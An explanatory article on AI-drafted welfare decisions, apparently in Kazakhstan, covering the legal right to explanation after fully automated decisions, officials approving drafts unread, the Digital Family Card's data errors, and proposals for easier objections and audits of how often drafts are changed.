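Article 43 of the Digital Code gives people the right to an explanation and to a review by an authorized specialist, but only after a fully automated decision and only in cases that other legislation specifies. A decision is not fully automated if a person assessed the circumstances or approved the result. An official who approves every AI draft without reading it could therefore deprive applicants of these rights. They could still file an ordinary appeal, but they would have no special right to learn what the AI had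 concluded.

Time pressure makes this more likely. An official with sixty drafts to approve in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. That may be enough time to check that nothing is missing, but it is hardly enough to question how the software assessed a family's home.

Officials reasonably argue that AI makes assessments faster and more objective. Two inspectors can judge the same apartment differently. AI can also find families who would never have applied. Since 2022, the Digital Family Card has identified people who may qualify for support, according to The Times of Central Asia, and it now covers more than 6.5 million families. Kazpravda.kz reports that the card uses 100 indicators from 20 state databases to estimate a family's need.

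Consistency helps less when the software or the data are wrong, because the same mistake affects every similar family. A household might look richer than it is because a database still lists a car it has sold. If the state then fails to offer support, the family may never learn that it was considered. The AI law also prohibits systems that assess and classify people over time by their behavior or personal characteristics, except where other laws allow it. The Digital Family Card presumably relies on that exception.

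An easy way to object would help. People have used eGov Mobile to file about 700,000 objections to some 2.5 million enforcement inscriptions, which are notaries' orders to collect a debt without a trial. Debtors have an unusually strong reason to object, but the number suggests many people will use a digital procedure if they get a clear decision and can respond in the same app.

Data on how often officials change the AI's drafts would also be useful. A rate near zero could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody reads them. To find out which, the government could ask specialists who have not seen the drafts to assess a sample of the same cases.
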